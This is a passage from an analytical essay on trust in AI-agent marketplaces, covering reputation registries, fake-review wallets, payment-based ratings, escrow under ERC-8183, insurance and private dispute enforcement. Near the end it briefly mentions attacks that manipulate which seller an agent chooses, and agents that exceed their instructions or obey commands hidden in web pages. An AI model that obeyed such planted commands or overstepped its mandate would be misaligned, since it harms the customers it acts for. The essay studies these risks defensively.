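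Shared funding suggests that the reviews are false but doesn't prove it. An exchange may be the first to fund the wallets of thousands of unrelated customers, and a platform like Nookplot could do the same for its users. The study excluded funders that were smart contracts, but this removes only some of these cases, and the study gives no error rate. The method can also miss an operator that funds each wallet from a different source.

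An innocent explanation is much harder to believe for the biggest groups. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder financed 20 reviewers who posted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and almost three-quarters of those ratings were exactly 70. On Base, a single operator funded 80 wallets through a contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction.

The percentages for BNB Smart Chain and Base are probably roughly right, because a few large groups account for so many of the ratings. The Ethereum percentage is less certain. Flagged reviewers there wrote only 41% of the ratings, and many of them may be ordinary users who share a source of funds. But for Ethereum agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the typical score by 11 points. The drop was about 16 points for agents with a declared service, so inflation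 was greatest among the agents a buyer was most likely to consider.

The standard has an optional field for proof of payment, but the contract doesn't check what reviewers put there. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings that claimed a payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Even if the contract required and checked proof, an operator could still pay its own agent from another of its wallets, get the money back and then leave a review.

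### Rating sellers by who pays them

Researchers at Circle, the company that issues USDC, designed Anduin, a rating system that ignores reviews and uses only payments. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) say in *Anduin* that earlier systems collected too few voluntary ratings, fewer than 4,000 in total. But Xiong and colleagues, their cited source, counted almost forty times as many. The better argument for using payments is that most of those ratings are worthless.

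Anduin rates sellers separately for each buyer rather than giving each seller one universal score. It starts with the sellers that the buyer already pays, identifies those sellers' other customers, and then finds which new sellers those customers also use.

Suppose a buyer has paid a data service $4. A large customer of the same service has paid it $8, and has also paid $8 to a new seller. A small customer has paid $1 to each. Ramji and colleagues treat these payments as pipes of different widths, and measure how much could flow from the buyer to the new seller. They test three versions:

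- In the basic version, everything has to pass through the buyer's own $4 pipe, so the new seller's rating is 4.
- The summed version gives each customer its own copy of that pipe. The large customer contributes 4 and the small one 1, for a rating of 5.
- The amplified version pools the two copies into one pipe of 8 that both customers can use. The large customer can now carry the full 8, so the rating is 8.

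An attacker can create any number of fake customers to pay its own seller, and it gets that money back. But a fake customer counts only to the extent that it has paid sellers the buyer already uses, and the attacker can't recover those payments. Ramji and colleagues prove that, in all three versions, an attacker that spends *m* on payments to those sellers can't get a rating above *m*, however many identities it creates.

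They tested the system on x402 payments from the 90 days before 21 June 2026, then checked which new seller each buyer paid next. They could test only 813 of the 136,646 buyers, because few came back within 30 days and even fewer tried an established seller that was new to them. The typical buyer had about 370 sellers to choose from.

The amplified version ranked the right seller first for 22.8% of these buyers. A simple popularity ranking managed 3.7%. Counting how many fellow customers used each seller, a standard method in online shopping, did just as well as Anduin at 23.2%, but it was far easier to manipulate. Getting a false seller to the top of all 813 lists would cost $358 under that method and $8,259 under Anduin, or a fifth of everything those buyers had spent. (The basic version was hard to manipulate too, but it gave many sellers the same score and was right only about 5% of the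 time.)

Less ambitious attacks cost much less. Reaching the top 25 on every list would cost $554, and ranking first with only the biggest buyer, which had spent $12,612, would cost $291. The net costs may be lower, because the attacker's payments to honest sellers buy real services that it may be able to use.

A more basic problem is that a payment doesn't show that the buyer was satisfied. In the running example, the seller that takes 10 and delivers nothing has received a real payment from an honest buyer, and Anduin would count that payment in the seller's favour. The proof assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker, so it covers sellers that invent customers but not ones that cheat real buyers.

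Repeat business is better evidence, since a buyer that has lost 10 seldom returns to the same seller. About half the buyer-seller pairs in the data had only one payment between them. When Ramji and colleagues counted the different days on which a buyer had paid a seller, instead of the amount paid, the amplified version's accuracy rose to 25.5%. Faking such a record takes time as well as money. They left this measure out of their main attack estimates because they couldn't estimate what the waiting would cost.

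### Limiting what a false record can win

Kadens notes that travellers paid for food and drink at an inn in coin, unless the innkeeper knew them or a local person stood surety. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a similar system for agents. It limits how much honest agents can lose at any one time, without trying to work out which sellers are honest.

Each agent trusts others up to a limit, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these trust links can support it. If a buyer trusts a broker up to 30 and the broker trusts a seller up to 10, the buyer can pay the seller 10, which the seller receives at once. The system reserves 10 on both links, so nobody else can use that trust until the buyer reports back.

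If the buyer is satisfied, the system frees both links and adds a direct link of 10 from the buyer to the seller. If the buyer complains, the system permanently removes the 10 from both links, which leaves the buyer's trust in the broker at 20 and the broker's trust in the seller at zero. If the buyer doesn't respond before a deadline, the system frees both links and adds nothing. Unlike a surety at an inn, the broker never has to repay the loss.

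Honest agents as a group can't have more at risk at any moment than the total trust they have extended to dishonest ones. A cheat can create 10,000 identities that all vouch for one another, but the money still has to reach them through the same few links from honest agents. When Zhang and colleagues added up to 10,000 false identities to a test network, the amount at risk stayed the same. Under two simple scoring rules, it grew in proportion to the number of identities. The test didn't involve real agents trying to cheat, so it mainly confirms that the software matches the proof.

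Newcomers get their first link from a "trust root", an agent that the designers assume to be honest. A new seller pays a nonrefundable fee, and the root trusts it up to that amount. In the running example, a seller would have to pay 10 to take a job of 10, and it would need five honest jobs to earn the fee back.

The limit doesn't remove the temptation to cheat later. After one honest job, the seller has a link of 10 from the root and another of 10 from its satisfied buyer. If it then robs two buyers at once, it ends up 12 ahead: 20 from the thefts plus 2 from the honest job, minus its fee of 10. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they limit losses at any one moment, not the total over time. If a buyer notices a fraud only after the deadline, the seller also keeps its links and can cheat again.

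A malicious buyer can also abuse the system by paying honest sellers to establish itself, then filing false complaints that destroy trust between honest agents. The damage depends on how many links a chain of trust may have. If the maximum is ten, each dollar the buyer pays to honest agents can destroy up to nine dollars of trust between them.

In today's sparse markets, AgentValve would also block a lot of honest trade. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 accounts from real Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments. At best, half went through, and 44 could not have been carried by any set of chains. In denser simulated networks, nearly all payments succeeded when the system could use chains of up to ten links and split a payment between two of them. Even a payment over a single direct link costs between 4 and 21 cents in fees on Ethereum. Those fees are too high for most current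 agent payments, which are for 10 cents or less, but trivial for a $100 job.

Both systems make it harder to fake a reputation. An operator with a thousand wallets can give itself a perfect score in a public registry, but it can't easily make a particular buyer's existing partners trust it. However, a buyer with no partners gets no help from Anduin, and in AgentValve has to start with a seller that a trust root already supports.

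### Should old records disappear?

In the United States, credit bureaus have to drop most negative entries after seven years. Agent registries could set a similar limit, and the running example suggests that a record doesn't need to last forever to deter cheating.

Suppose a seller that cheats is excluded from its next few trades and then has its record wiped clean. It loses as much as it would under a probation of the same length, so with δ = 0.95, five trades are enough to deter cheating. A permanent record would be a stronger deterrent, but it would also do more harm to honest sellers who are wrongly accused. If 1% of an honest seller's trades lead to a false complaint, permanent exclusion reduces its expected lifetime profit from 40 to about 34. Exclusion for five trades reduces it only to about 38, and honesty is still slightly more profitable than cheating.

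As with probation, exclusion must last longer to deter less patient sellers. Counting trades makes more sense than counting days, because some agents might miss five trades in a minute. Exclusion of any length fails if a cheat can take a new name for free.

Old records may not be very useful in any case. When Ramji and colleagues varied how many days of past payments Anduin used, its accuracy was 12.9% with 15 days, peaked at 24.7% with 30, and fell slightly to 22.8% with 90. Older payments helped it find more sellers, but not pick the right one. The market was only about a year old, and the test measured which sellers buyers chose, not whether those sellers were honest, so the result doesn't establish 30 days as a general rule.

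If records can be deleted by agreement between the parties, instead of only on a fixed expiry date, a seller can pay to hide misconduct. In ERC-8004, the standard average leaves out ratings that reviewers have withdrawn. Suppose a seller robs ten buyers of 10 each and only one posts a bad rating. The seller can refund that buyer in exchange for withdrawing the rating. It then keeps the other 90, and its average shows no trace of the theft. A registry could prevent this by keeping the rating in the average until it expires and adding a note that the seller paid compensation.

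### What a record predicts after the model changes

A merchant's record referred to the same person, even if he changed over the years. In ERC-8004, the record belongs to a token, and the operator can replace the model behind it and keep all the ratings. Hadfield and Koh add that an agent's goals may shift even without a replacement, because people reprogram it or because it changes its own preferences to suit its plans.

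An agent that has failed on 2 of 200 jobs has a failure rate of 1%. If its operator switches to a cheaper model that fails 10% of the time, and the agent then fails on 5 of its next 50 jobs, its full record will show a failure rate of 2.8%, which still looks respectable. A record of only the last 50 jobs would show the true 10%.

But short records are unreliable in a different way. An agent that fails 3% of the time has more than a one-in-five chance of completing 50 jobs without a failure, so buyers would often mistake it for a perfect one. A registry could show both recent results and the long-run average, so that buyers could notice when recent results are much worse.

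Part of an agent's record is still useful after its operator switches to a different model. The operator usually determines whether failed jobs are refunded or a deposit is kept to cover claims, while the accuracy of the work depends much more on the model. It would therefore make sense to keep a lasting record for the operator and a separate one for each version of the agent.

If buyers treated every new version as a newcomer, an honest operator would face probation again after each update, and might delay improvements or update the model without telling anyone. A milder rule would let a new version inherit part of the old one's record and earn the rest. Either rule works only if buyers can tell that the model has changed, and at present they usually have to rely on the operator to tell them.

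## Which forms of intermediated payment carry over?

A buyer that can't tell whether a seller has switched models can still trade safely if a third party guarantees the deal or holds the money until the work arrives. Merchants had several ways of using such third parties, which let them trade while knowing less about one another, but someone still had to know the trader, check the delivery or bear the loss.

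### How merchants used other people's credit

A bill of exchange is a written order to pay a fixed sum, usually at a later date. Medieval bills could be used only within a small group. Accominotti and Ugolini (2019), in *International Trade Finance from the Origins to the Present*, describe one from 1399–1400 that involved four Florentines, two in Flanders and two in Catalonia. An exporter in Bruges sold the bill to a banker there for cash. The banker sent it to his correspondent in Barcelona, who collected the money from the importer. The banker couldn't sell the bill to anyone else, so he had to finance the trade himself until the importer paid.

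In sixteenth-century Antwerp, merchants won recognition that whoever held a credit document had the full rights of the original creditor. A holder could then sell a bill by endorsing it, or signing it over to the buyer. Endorsers became liable if the bill went unpaid, so a new holder needed to trust only one of the people who had signed. Santarosa (2015), in *Financing Long-Distance Trade*, argues that this joint liability made it possible to finance distant trade among strangers without banks.

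Just before the First World War, bills payable in London financed about half of world trade. *The Origination and Distribution of Money Market Instruments* (Accominotti, Lucena-Piquero and Ugolini, 2020) traces one such bill. On 10 August 1910, the Moscow firm L. Bauer & Co. drew a bill for £3,000, payable after three months by the London bank Kleinworts. Bauer sold it to another bank, which sold it the same day to the Union Discount Company in London. Kleinworts signed the bill on 15 August, committing itself to pay whether or not it received the money from its customer. It paid when the bill fell due. The Union Discount Company could rely on Kleinworts' signature without knowing Bauer, or even whether the bill financed a shipment of goods.

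Kleinworts did have to know its customers. It kept books of reports on foreign firms, and one report described a family of fur and leather dealers near Hamburg as reputable and solvent. Accominotti and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the 23,493 bills that the Bank of England bought in 1906, which involved 3,554 borrowers, 1,439 guarantors and 145 discounters (firms that bought bills and resold them). About half of the borrowers who appeared more than once had more discounters than guarantors. If firms had paired up at random, fewer than 5% would have. Borrowers apparently depended on a few guarantors who knew them, and could then sell their debts to many firms that didn't. The Bank bought only about 2.5% of London bills that year and didn't choose them at random, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole market.

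A letter of credit, which exporters still use, replaces the buyer's promise to pay with a bank's. The buyer's bank pays once the seller presents documents showing that the goods have shipped, and the seller's bank often guarantees payment too. The banks check the documents but not the cargo, so the buyer has protection if the seller ships nothing but may still pay for poor goods.

Underwriters took on the loss itself. In a 2026 opinion piece for The Korea Herald, Christian Catalini, a co-founder of the payments company Lightspark, explains how this worked in Edward Lloyd's London coffeehouse in 1688. A merchant would describe his ship, captain, route and cargo, and a stranger would sign under the description, agreeing to pay if the ship didn't come back.

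An AI agent can easily produce a valid digital signature, but its guarantee is worthless if the agent has no money to back it. Kleinworts' signature on a bill had value because the bank had assets that the bill's holder could pursue. A chain of endorsements would therefore protect an agent's counterparty only if at least one signer is a solvent firm within reach of a court or has locked up money in advance.

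### What escrow changes

Escrow goes further than a guarantee because a third party already holds the money. In the running example, the buyer gives the third party 10 before the seller starts work that costs 8. An evaluator, which can be a person, a firm or a program, then decides whether the seller has delivered. The seller receives the 10 if the evaluator accepts the work, and otherwise the buyer gets it back. With a perfect evaluator, an honest seller earns 2 and a cheat earns nothing.

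Real evaluators make mistakes. Let *r* be the chance that the evaluator rejects good work, and *a* the chance that it accepts work the seller never did. An honest seller earns 10(1 − *r*) − 8 on average, and a cheat earns 10*a*. Honesty pays when

*r* + *a* ≤ 0.2.

If the evaluator wrongly rejects good work 5% of the time, honest work earns 1.5 on average. Cheating earns no more than that as long as the evaluator accepts undelivered work at most 15% of the time. This condition doesn't depend on the discount factor, so checking the delivery can replace knowing the trader, even when the seller is anonymous and will never trade again.

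The 0.2 is the seller's profit as a share of the price. If the work cost 9.5 instead of 8, the two error rates could add up to no more than 5%. A higher price leaves more room for error. If the work costs 8, an evaluator that is wrong 15% of the time in each direction would be good enough at a price of 11.43, provided the buyer is willing to pay that much.

A cheat may also deliver a cheap imitation of the work. Suppose a language model can write a plausible but useless report at a cost of 1, and the evaluator passes such reports half the time. The cheat then earns 4 on average, compared with the honest seller's 1.5. The evaluator would have to pass no more than a quarter of these reports to make cheating no more profitable than honest work. Escrow therefore suits work that a program can test, such as code that must produce known results, much better than it suits research or advice.

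The condition also compares profits on a single job, but a cheat that does no work can accept any number of jobs. Suppose the evaluator passes 10% of undelivered work. An honest seller with the capacity for 100 jobs earns 150 on average. An operator that accepts 1,000 jobs through disposable wallets and does none of them collects 1,000. The other 900 buyers get refunds but lose time. A deposit of 1.12 per job, compared with the 8 needed without escrow, would make this scheme lose money if sellers forfeited it whenever the evaluator rejected their work. It would cost an honest seller only about 0.06 per job.

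### Job escrow under ERC-8183

Payment systems for agents came before escrow. As Gatta and colleagues note, a standard for escrow on Ethereum followed only in February 2026, nine months after x402. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, set out this standard, which is still a draft. A job goes through these steps:

1. The buyer creates a job with a description, a deadline and the address of one evaluator. It can name the seller now or later.
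2. Once the two sides have set a price, the buyer pays it into a contract on the blockchain. After this, the buyer can't withdraw the money on its own before the deadline.
3. The seller does the work and submits a reference to it, such as a digital fingerprint of the file.
4. The evaluator accepts the work, and the contract pays the seller minus any fees. Or it rejects the work, and the contract refunds the buyer.
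5. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger a refund, even if the seller has already submitted the work.

Nobody can appeal the outcome within the system. The evaluator can be another contract that checks a mathematical proof that the seller did a computation correctly. This arrangement is closest to a letter of credit, because payment depends on whether a document passes a fixed test.

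The buyer can also be the evaluator, in which case escrow shows the seller that the money exists but not that the buyer will release it. A buyer with a disposable wallet can read the work, reject it and take back its 10, leaving the seller 8 worse off. Escrow has then moved the commitment problem from the seller to the buyer. A slow independent evaluator can cause the same loss unintentionally, because the seller goes unpaid if someone claims the refund before the evaluator approves the work.

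A contributor to the discussion thread for *ERC-8183* asks why a buyer that has hired a separate evaluator can't release the money itself when satisfied. This would be faster, and the evaluator would check only disputed jobs. If checking a job costs 0.5 and buyers object to one job in twenty, the average checking cost falls to 0.025 per job. Some buyers would stay silent even when satisfied, so the rule for jobs the buyer doesn't respond to would matter more. Refunding the buyer in those cases favours dishonest buyers, and paying the seller favours sellers whose customers are inattentive.

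### Keeping the evaluator honest

A false decision on a job of 10 is worth up to 10 to one of the parties, and an evaluator may earn only 0.1 for judging it. If an evaluator handles 1,000 jobs a round at that fee and δ = 0.9, its future income is worth 900, so it would refuse a bribe of 10 if taking one meant losing all its business. But it controls 10,000 at any moment, and if it secretly runs the sellers, it could accept every job in one round, collect the 10,000 and disappear.

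Another contributor to the *ERC-8183* thread describes three defences. Evaluators would put up a stake that they lose if they consistently judge badly, wait through a warm-up period before judging, and get jobs at random, with odds proportional to their stake, so that a buyer can't choose a friend. The contributor notes that the loss has to exceed the gain from corruption. In the example, the stake would have to be more than 9,000. Someone would also have to decide when an evaluator deserved to lose it.

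Random assignment limits collusion but doesn't end it. Suppose other evaluators never pass undelivered work and reject good work 5% of the time. A seller that secretly owns a fifth of the total stake gets its own evaluator for a fifth of its jobs. That evaluator never rejects the seller's good work, so the overall rejection rate falls to 4%. On average, the seller then earns 1.6 by being honest and 2 by cheating, so cheating is more profitable unless the seller could lose its stake.

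The sample code that Crapis and colleagues publish with the standard pays the evaluator's fee only when the evaluator accepts the work. An evaluator that checks the work carefully and then rejects it earns nothing, so it has a reason to be lenient. A flat fee for each decision would remove this bias.

The sample code also lets its administrator replace the contract's code and set fees of up to 100% of the payment. The contract applies the fee in force when the evaluator accepts the work, rather than when the seller agreed to the job. The written standard has the buyer state the price it expects, so that nobody can change it at the last moment, but the sample code leaves out this check. A seller could raise its price just before the buyer pays, up to the amount the buyer has allowed the contract to take. Developers can fix these problems in their own versions, but a buyer would need to inspect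 the version it uses.

### Signed authorisations and chargebacks

Card networks pay the seller first and reverse the payment if something goes wrong. When an agent buys for a customer, the networks also need to establish what the customer allowed the agent to do.

With a signed purchase authorisation, the customer approves a statement of what the agent may buy, the highest price and an expiry date, and the customer's device signs it. The agent presents the statement at checkout. The merchant or payment company verifies the signature and refuses the purchase if it doesn't match the terms. The signed statement remains as evidence if the customer later disputes the purchase.

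An agent's credential shows who the agent belongs to. Catalini reports that American Express has extended its dispute system to registered agents, and that Visa and Mastercard have introduced tokens specific to each agent.

Neither document shows that the seller delivered, or that the purchase was sensible. Desai and Riedl cite a reporter whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. A signed limit of $10 would have blocked the purchase, but a signed instruction to buy eggs with no price limit would have helped the seller win a dispute.

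Customers rely on chargebacks when goods aren't delivered. The arithmetic resembles that of escrow. If banks wrongly reverse 5% of an honest seller's payments, the seller earns 1.5 per job on average. A thief earns no more than that if banks reverse at least 85% of thefts. But a chargeback starts only when a customer notices the problem and complains, whereas an evaluator checks every job.

The bank also has to recover the money from somebody. If the merchant has disappeared, the merchant's bank usually bears the loss, so it has a reason to screen merchants before admitting them. This puts the merchant's bank in much the same position as Kleinworts. Catalini sees the history of payments as a series of such guarantees. BankAmericard began in 1958 by mailing 60,000 cards to residents of Fresno, California. Merchants could accept the cards from strangers because the bank took on the credit risk.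 PayPal later absorbed fraud between strangers online, and Amazon covered the cost of disappointing purchases.

Ordinary x402 payments have neither escrow nor chargebacks, so buyers depend on the software to deliver what they paid for. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) tested, among other things, whether each payment matched a service and could be used only once. The tests covered more than 25,000 payment requests in 48 configurations, mostly on simulated or test blockchains, and confirmed every type of attack the researchers had identified. An audit of three software kits and four live services found 11 vulnerabilities, and the researchers reported problems privately to Coinbase.

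Attackers could also influence which seller an agent chose. The study measured an "agent selection bias" of up to 71.8% when attackers manipulated the information describing a service, and up to 60.2% when they added five false identities. These are the largest effects in experiments, not rates of loss in real trade. Escrow would limit a misled buyer's losses but wouldn't prevent the buyer from choosing the wrong seller.

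Who can repair such a flaw depends on where it lies. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) separates faults in the x402 protocol from faults in the software kits and in how individual sellers set them up. A seller can correct its own settings, but a fault in the protocol affects everyone who uses it. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) extends this kind of checking to three other payment protocols and concentrates on details that must stay consistent throughout a transaction. If those details changed partway through, a buyer could, for instance, authorise one purchase and pay for another.

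### Insuring what agents do

Catalini argues that agents now need the kind of backing Lloyd's customers provided. Machines can carry out transactions far more cheaply than people can check them, so he expects firms to compete over who will stand behind an agent's actions. He cites ElevenLabs, which already sells voice agents with insurance included. He describes it as the first AI vendor to do this, but doesn't give the price, the limits or any record of claims. His company works in payments, so he has an interest in how this market develops.

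Insurance refunds a cheated buyer but doesn't necessarily deter cheating, because the seller still has the buyer's payment. The seller loses by cheating only if the insurer can recover the money or refuse to cover the seller again. An anonymous thief would gladly pay a small premium to gain buyers' trust, so an insurer has to find out who operates an agent before covering it. With insurance, a specialist vets the seller instead of the buyer having to do it, while escrow with a good evaluator makes most of that vetting unnecessary.

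The insurer also has to set a price. Catalini points out that the card networks have records on stolen card numbers and dishonest merchants, but he says nobody yet has data on agents that exceed their instructions or obey commands an attacker has hidden in a web page.

Data on ordinary mistakes could accumulate quickly. If an agent completes 300 jobs without a failure, an insurer can be about 95% confident that the agent's failure rate is below 1%, and some agents could do 300 jobs in an hour. But a flaw that makes every copy of an agent fail on the same day might never appear in those records, however many jobs they cover.

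Such a flaw greatly affects the premium. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents for a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a claim of 10, so claims average 0.10 per agent. The insurer also needs a reserve for bad years, and its investors expect a 10% return on that reserve.

| How the 1,000 agents fail | Reserve | Premium per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 200 | 0.12 |
| In 20 groups of 50, each sharing a model | 1,000 | 0.20 |
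| All together | 10,000 | 1.10 |

In the top two rows, claims would exceed the reserve less than once in 500 years. In the bottom row, the reserve covers every possible claim, and the premium is more than half of the seller's profit of 2. An insurer can therefore charge much less if it spreads its business over many models, provided those models don't share flaws.

London's guarantors twice suffered losses of this kind. Accominotti and Ugolini describe how several continental countries stopped foreign payments during the crisis of July 1914. Borrowers couldn't send money to London, but the firms that had guaranteed their bills still owed the full amounts, and several couldn't pay. The British government and the Bank of England prevented a collapse by letting these firms postpone payment and borrow. In 1931, restrictions in Germany and Central Europe froze debts again. London's specialised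 guarantors, which did much of their business there, suffered more than the large American banks, whose business was more varied.

These firms reportedly had a rule limiting their guarantees to three or four times their capital and reserves. At four times, a firm would lose all its capital and reserves if a quarter of its guarantees failed together and it recovered nothing. That limit is reasonable for independent borrowers, but not for a thousand copies of one agent, which could all default at once.

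### Where escrow fails

An evaluator can judge only what it can see before the deadline. Some flaws appear later, for example when a forecast turns out wrong or a program fails under heavy use. Suppose a seller is paid 10 and can spend 1 on work that always passes inspection but always fails within a year. It earns 9, compared with 2 for honest work. The buyer could hold back part of the price until the year is over. At an interest rate of 5%, it would have to hold back about 7.4 to make honest work the more profitable choice, and the delay would cost an honest seller about 0.37.

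Merchants avoided such waits by selling their bills. The bills in the 1906 data had 44 days to run on average, at an interest rate of 4.17%, so a merchant owed 10 could have given up about 0.05 to get the cash at once. Under ERC-8183, the seller has no separate claim to sell, because the contract pays only the seller recorded on the job and nobody can change that entry. Even if the seller had such a claim, anyone buying it would want a discount for the risk that the evaluator rejects the work. A London bill was easier to sell because the guarantor owed the money whatever happened to the goods.

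Escrow costs too much for very small payments. A job under ERC-8183 takes at least five blockchain transactions. If each cost as much as posting a rating did in Xiong and colleagues' data, the total would be about 1.4 cents on Base and 28 cents on Ethereum. At the running example's margins, the seller makes a profit of 2 cents on a 10-cent job. Fees on Base would take about two-thirds of that, not counting the evaluator's fee.

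Buyers can reduce the cost by putting many small purchases into one escrow. With 1,000 calls at 10 cents each, the fees on Base are trivial compared with the $100 total, and the evaluator can check a sample of 20 calls. The sample would catch a seller that skipped a tenth of the calls 88% of the time, but one that skipped only one in a hundred just 18% of the time. This works for a buyer that keeps using the same service, but a buyer that wants a single 10-cent answer does better to pay and accept the risk.

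Even an honest intermediary can take most of the gains from trade if traders can't avoid it. When honest work earns 1.5 on average, a sole escrow service could charge almost that much before sellers gave up. Accominotti and Ugolini report that London's guarantors profited from controlling access to the market, and that foreigners resented the "tribute" they paid.

Guaranteeing bills never became very concentrated, though. In the 1906 data, the 15 largest guarantors had about 35% of the market, while the 15 largest discounters had more than 70%. Accominotti and colleagues attribute this to guarantors' need to know their customers personally, which was hard to do with thousands of firms. An automated evaluator has no such limit, because its owner can run the same program on any number of jobs. Evaluation for agents may therefore become as concentrated as discounting was.

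Competition would keep fees down but might make evaluators less strict. When New York banks challenged London in the 1920s, the fees for guaranteeing bills fell, and contemporaries complained that standards fell too. Evaluators that compete for jobs could also be tempted to lower their standards, particularly if they earn a fee only when they approve the work.

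## Who settles disputes between agents, and why would the loser pay?

An evaluator can settle a job while the money is still in escrow. Once the seller has been paid, a buyer with a complaint needs someone to hear it and needs the seller to return the money. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) explains why a loser might obey a private judge who cannot force anyone to pay.

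### A judge without police

In their model, traders meet in pairs, no two ever meet twice, and nobody can see how a partner behaved before. Left to themselves, they all cheat in every trade. Milgrom and colleagues then add a judge, called the law merchant, who keeps records and hears complaints. Each round has six steps:

1. Before trading, each side may pay the judge to find out whether the other has any unpaid judgments. Both sides learn who asked.
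2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A victim may complain, at a further cost, but only if that victim asked in step 1.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge orders the cheat to pay damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses.
6. The judge records any refusal and reports it to whoever asks in later rounds.

Traders refuse to deal with anyone who has an unpaid judgment, and they also refuse if either side didn't ask.

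In the running example, let *q* be the fee each side pays to ask, *C* the buyer's cost of complaining, and *J* the damages. The system keeps the seller honest if three conditions hold:

- *J* is at least 8. Otherwise the seller gains by cheating and then paying.
- *J* is at least *C*. Otherwise the buyer won't bother to complain.
- *J* is at most (2 − *q*)δ/(1 − δ), the value of the seller's future trade. Otherwise the seller would rather leave the market than pay.

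With *q* = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the seller's future trade is worth 17.1. Any award between 8 and 17.1 then works, including a full refund of 10, as long as complaining costs the buyer less than the award. At δ = 0.82 the upper limit falls to about 8.7. The seller would still pay an award of 8, but if the judge ordered a full refund, the seller would refuse and the buyer would get nothing.

Paying can also cost the loser more than the victim receives. If a merchant had to sell land in a hurry and lost half its value, an award of 10 would cost him 20, and he would leave. Agents that pay in stablecoins largely avoid this problem. In the paper's hardest example, a discount factor of 0.9 is still enough to keep the system working, even though cheating earns seven times the honest profit, asking uses up a third of that profit, complaining costs three times that profit, and half of what the loser gives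 up never reaches the victim.

Checking a partner's record mostly benefits other traders by deterring cheats, so each trader would rather leave it to someone else. Milgrom and colleagues solve this by having traders pay a judge to check the record and letting only those who paid bring a complaint. A trader who skips the fee has no protection, and the partner knows it. The fees also give the judge an income when there are no disputes.

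The judge only has to reveal whether a trader has an unpaid judgment. A loser who pays has a clean record again, so one offence doesn't permanently stop them from trading. If everyone follows the rules, nobody cheats or complains, so the only running cost is *q*.

### When the judge is corrupt

A judge who controls reputations could try to blackmail honest traders, but a seller that values future trade enough will refuse to pay. Suppose the judge threatens to report a false unpaid judgment against a seller with a clean record unless it pays a bribe. If the seller refuses, it loses this round's trade but keeps future trade worth 17.1 at a discount factor of δ = 0.9. If it pays, both sides expect the judge to demand everything the seller could make in each later round, so its future trade is worth nothing. The most it can then earn is 9.9, minus the bribe, by cheating its current partner. The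 seller therefore refuses, and the judge has no reason to make the threat because doing so only loses a fee. This result requires a discount factor of about 0.84, slightly higher than the 0.81 needed to keep the seller honest when the judge is honest.

Milgrom and colleagues deal with only this one kind of corruption. They expect the hardest kind to prevent is a guilty trader bribing the judge to hide an unpaid judgment, since the trader can then cheat the next partner out of 10 and share the money with the judge. An agent market could make this much harder by publishing every judgment on a public ledger, but that would not stop a judge from taking a bribe to decide a case wrongly.

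### Did merchants have such judges?

The historical evidence for this system is poor. Kadens argues in *The Medieval Law Merchant* that merchants never created a uniform law of their own. As far as is known, the phrase *lex mercatoria*, or "law merchant", first appeared in England in the late thirteenth century. It referred mainly to procedure in certain courts that served both local people and travelling merchants. The rules varied even within England. A royal charter of 1303 promised merchants speedy justice under the law merchant, but required officials to investigate contract disputes by the customs of the town or fair where the contract was made. The idea of one law for all merchants took hold only in the seventeenth century, when English writers used it in a dispute over which courts should hear commercial cases.

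The fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France, partly inspired the model, but Edwards and Ogilvie find in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* that public institutions enforced contracts there. An article on Naked Capitalism (2015) says the fairs had a dedicated public court and no private judges. Milgrom and colleagues allow that the judge might be a local official. They also write that the fairs controlled who could enter and jailed merchants caught cheating, which gave merchants a much stronger reason to pay than anything in their model.

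The criticism removes the model's best example but doesn't affect its logic. A judge with no power to enforce rulings can still get losers to pay if they want to keep trading and others check the judge's records. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, thinks the model's most useful result is that traders need so little information. A blockchain's complete history of everyone's payments is far more than this system requires. He adds that modern litigation is often so expensive that people are effectively back in the eleventh century, with a legal right they can't afford to use.

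The model relies on traders checking every partner, which suits agents better than merchants. Milgrom and colleagues suggest that states took over partly because a court that can seize property saves traders the cost of these checks. Software can check a public list for almost nothing, so such a court would save agents little. But the model has only one trading centre, while agents use several blockchains with separate registries. A seller with an unpaid judgment on one blockchain can move to another unless buyers check every registry.

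### How courts can weaken a boycott

Private enforcement and public courts can both reach some agents' operators, so agents won't have to choose between them. Masten and Prüfer (2013), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, model how the two interact. They place traders around a circle, where distance represents differences in location, knowledge or skill. Distance affects how likely two traders are to meet, how much they gain by cooperating, and whether news of cheating reaches others. Courts can impose heavier penalties than a community can, but as outsiders they find it harder to tell whether someone broke a deal.

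Masten and Prüfer find that courts and community sanctions each protect some trades that the other can't. Community sanctions also make cooperation possible in trades where a court's penalty alone would be too weak. But courts weaken community boycotts, because some buyers who are protected by a court will trade with a known cheat whom they would otherwise have avoided.

Card protection could have this effect on agents. Suppose four of a seller's ten buyers pay by card and can reverse the charge, while the other six pay with stablecoins. The four have little reason to avoid a seller that cheated one of the six. The seller then loses only 60% of its future trade, and the discount factor needed to keep it honest with the unprotected buyers rises from 0.8 to about 0.87. A marketplace could prevent this by suspending a seller from every payment method until it pays what it owes on any of them.

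### Proving what the agent was told to do

Medieval courts let merchants use their account books as evidence, and an agent's log is the nearest modern equivalent. A log is much more detailed, but its owner can alter it without leaving a visible trace. Fisher and McCormack (2026), in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, ask which record should count when two agents' records differ. They propose recording the parties, the terms, the governing law and the moment of consent on a blockchain, where neither side can change them later. To keep the terms private, the agents could publish only a digital fingerprint of the terms both have signed.

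Such a record shows which key signed the agreement, but not who controls the key or what that person wanted. Mondaq gives the example of a customer who tells an assistant to find the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair they would never have chosen. The agent stayed within the budget but may not have followed the instructions. In other disputes, a criminal may have altered a real agent's instructions or sent an agent to impersonate it. These cases look alike at first but could end very differently.

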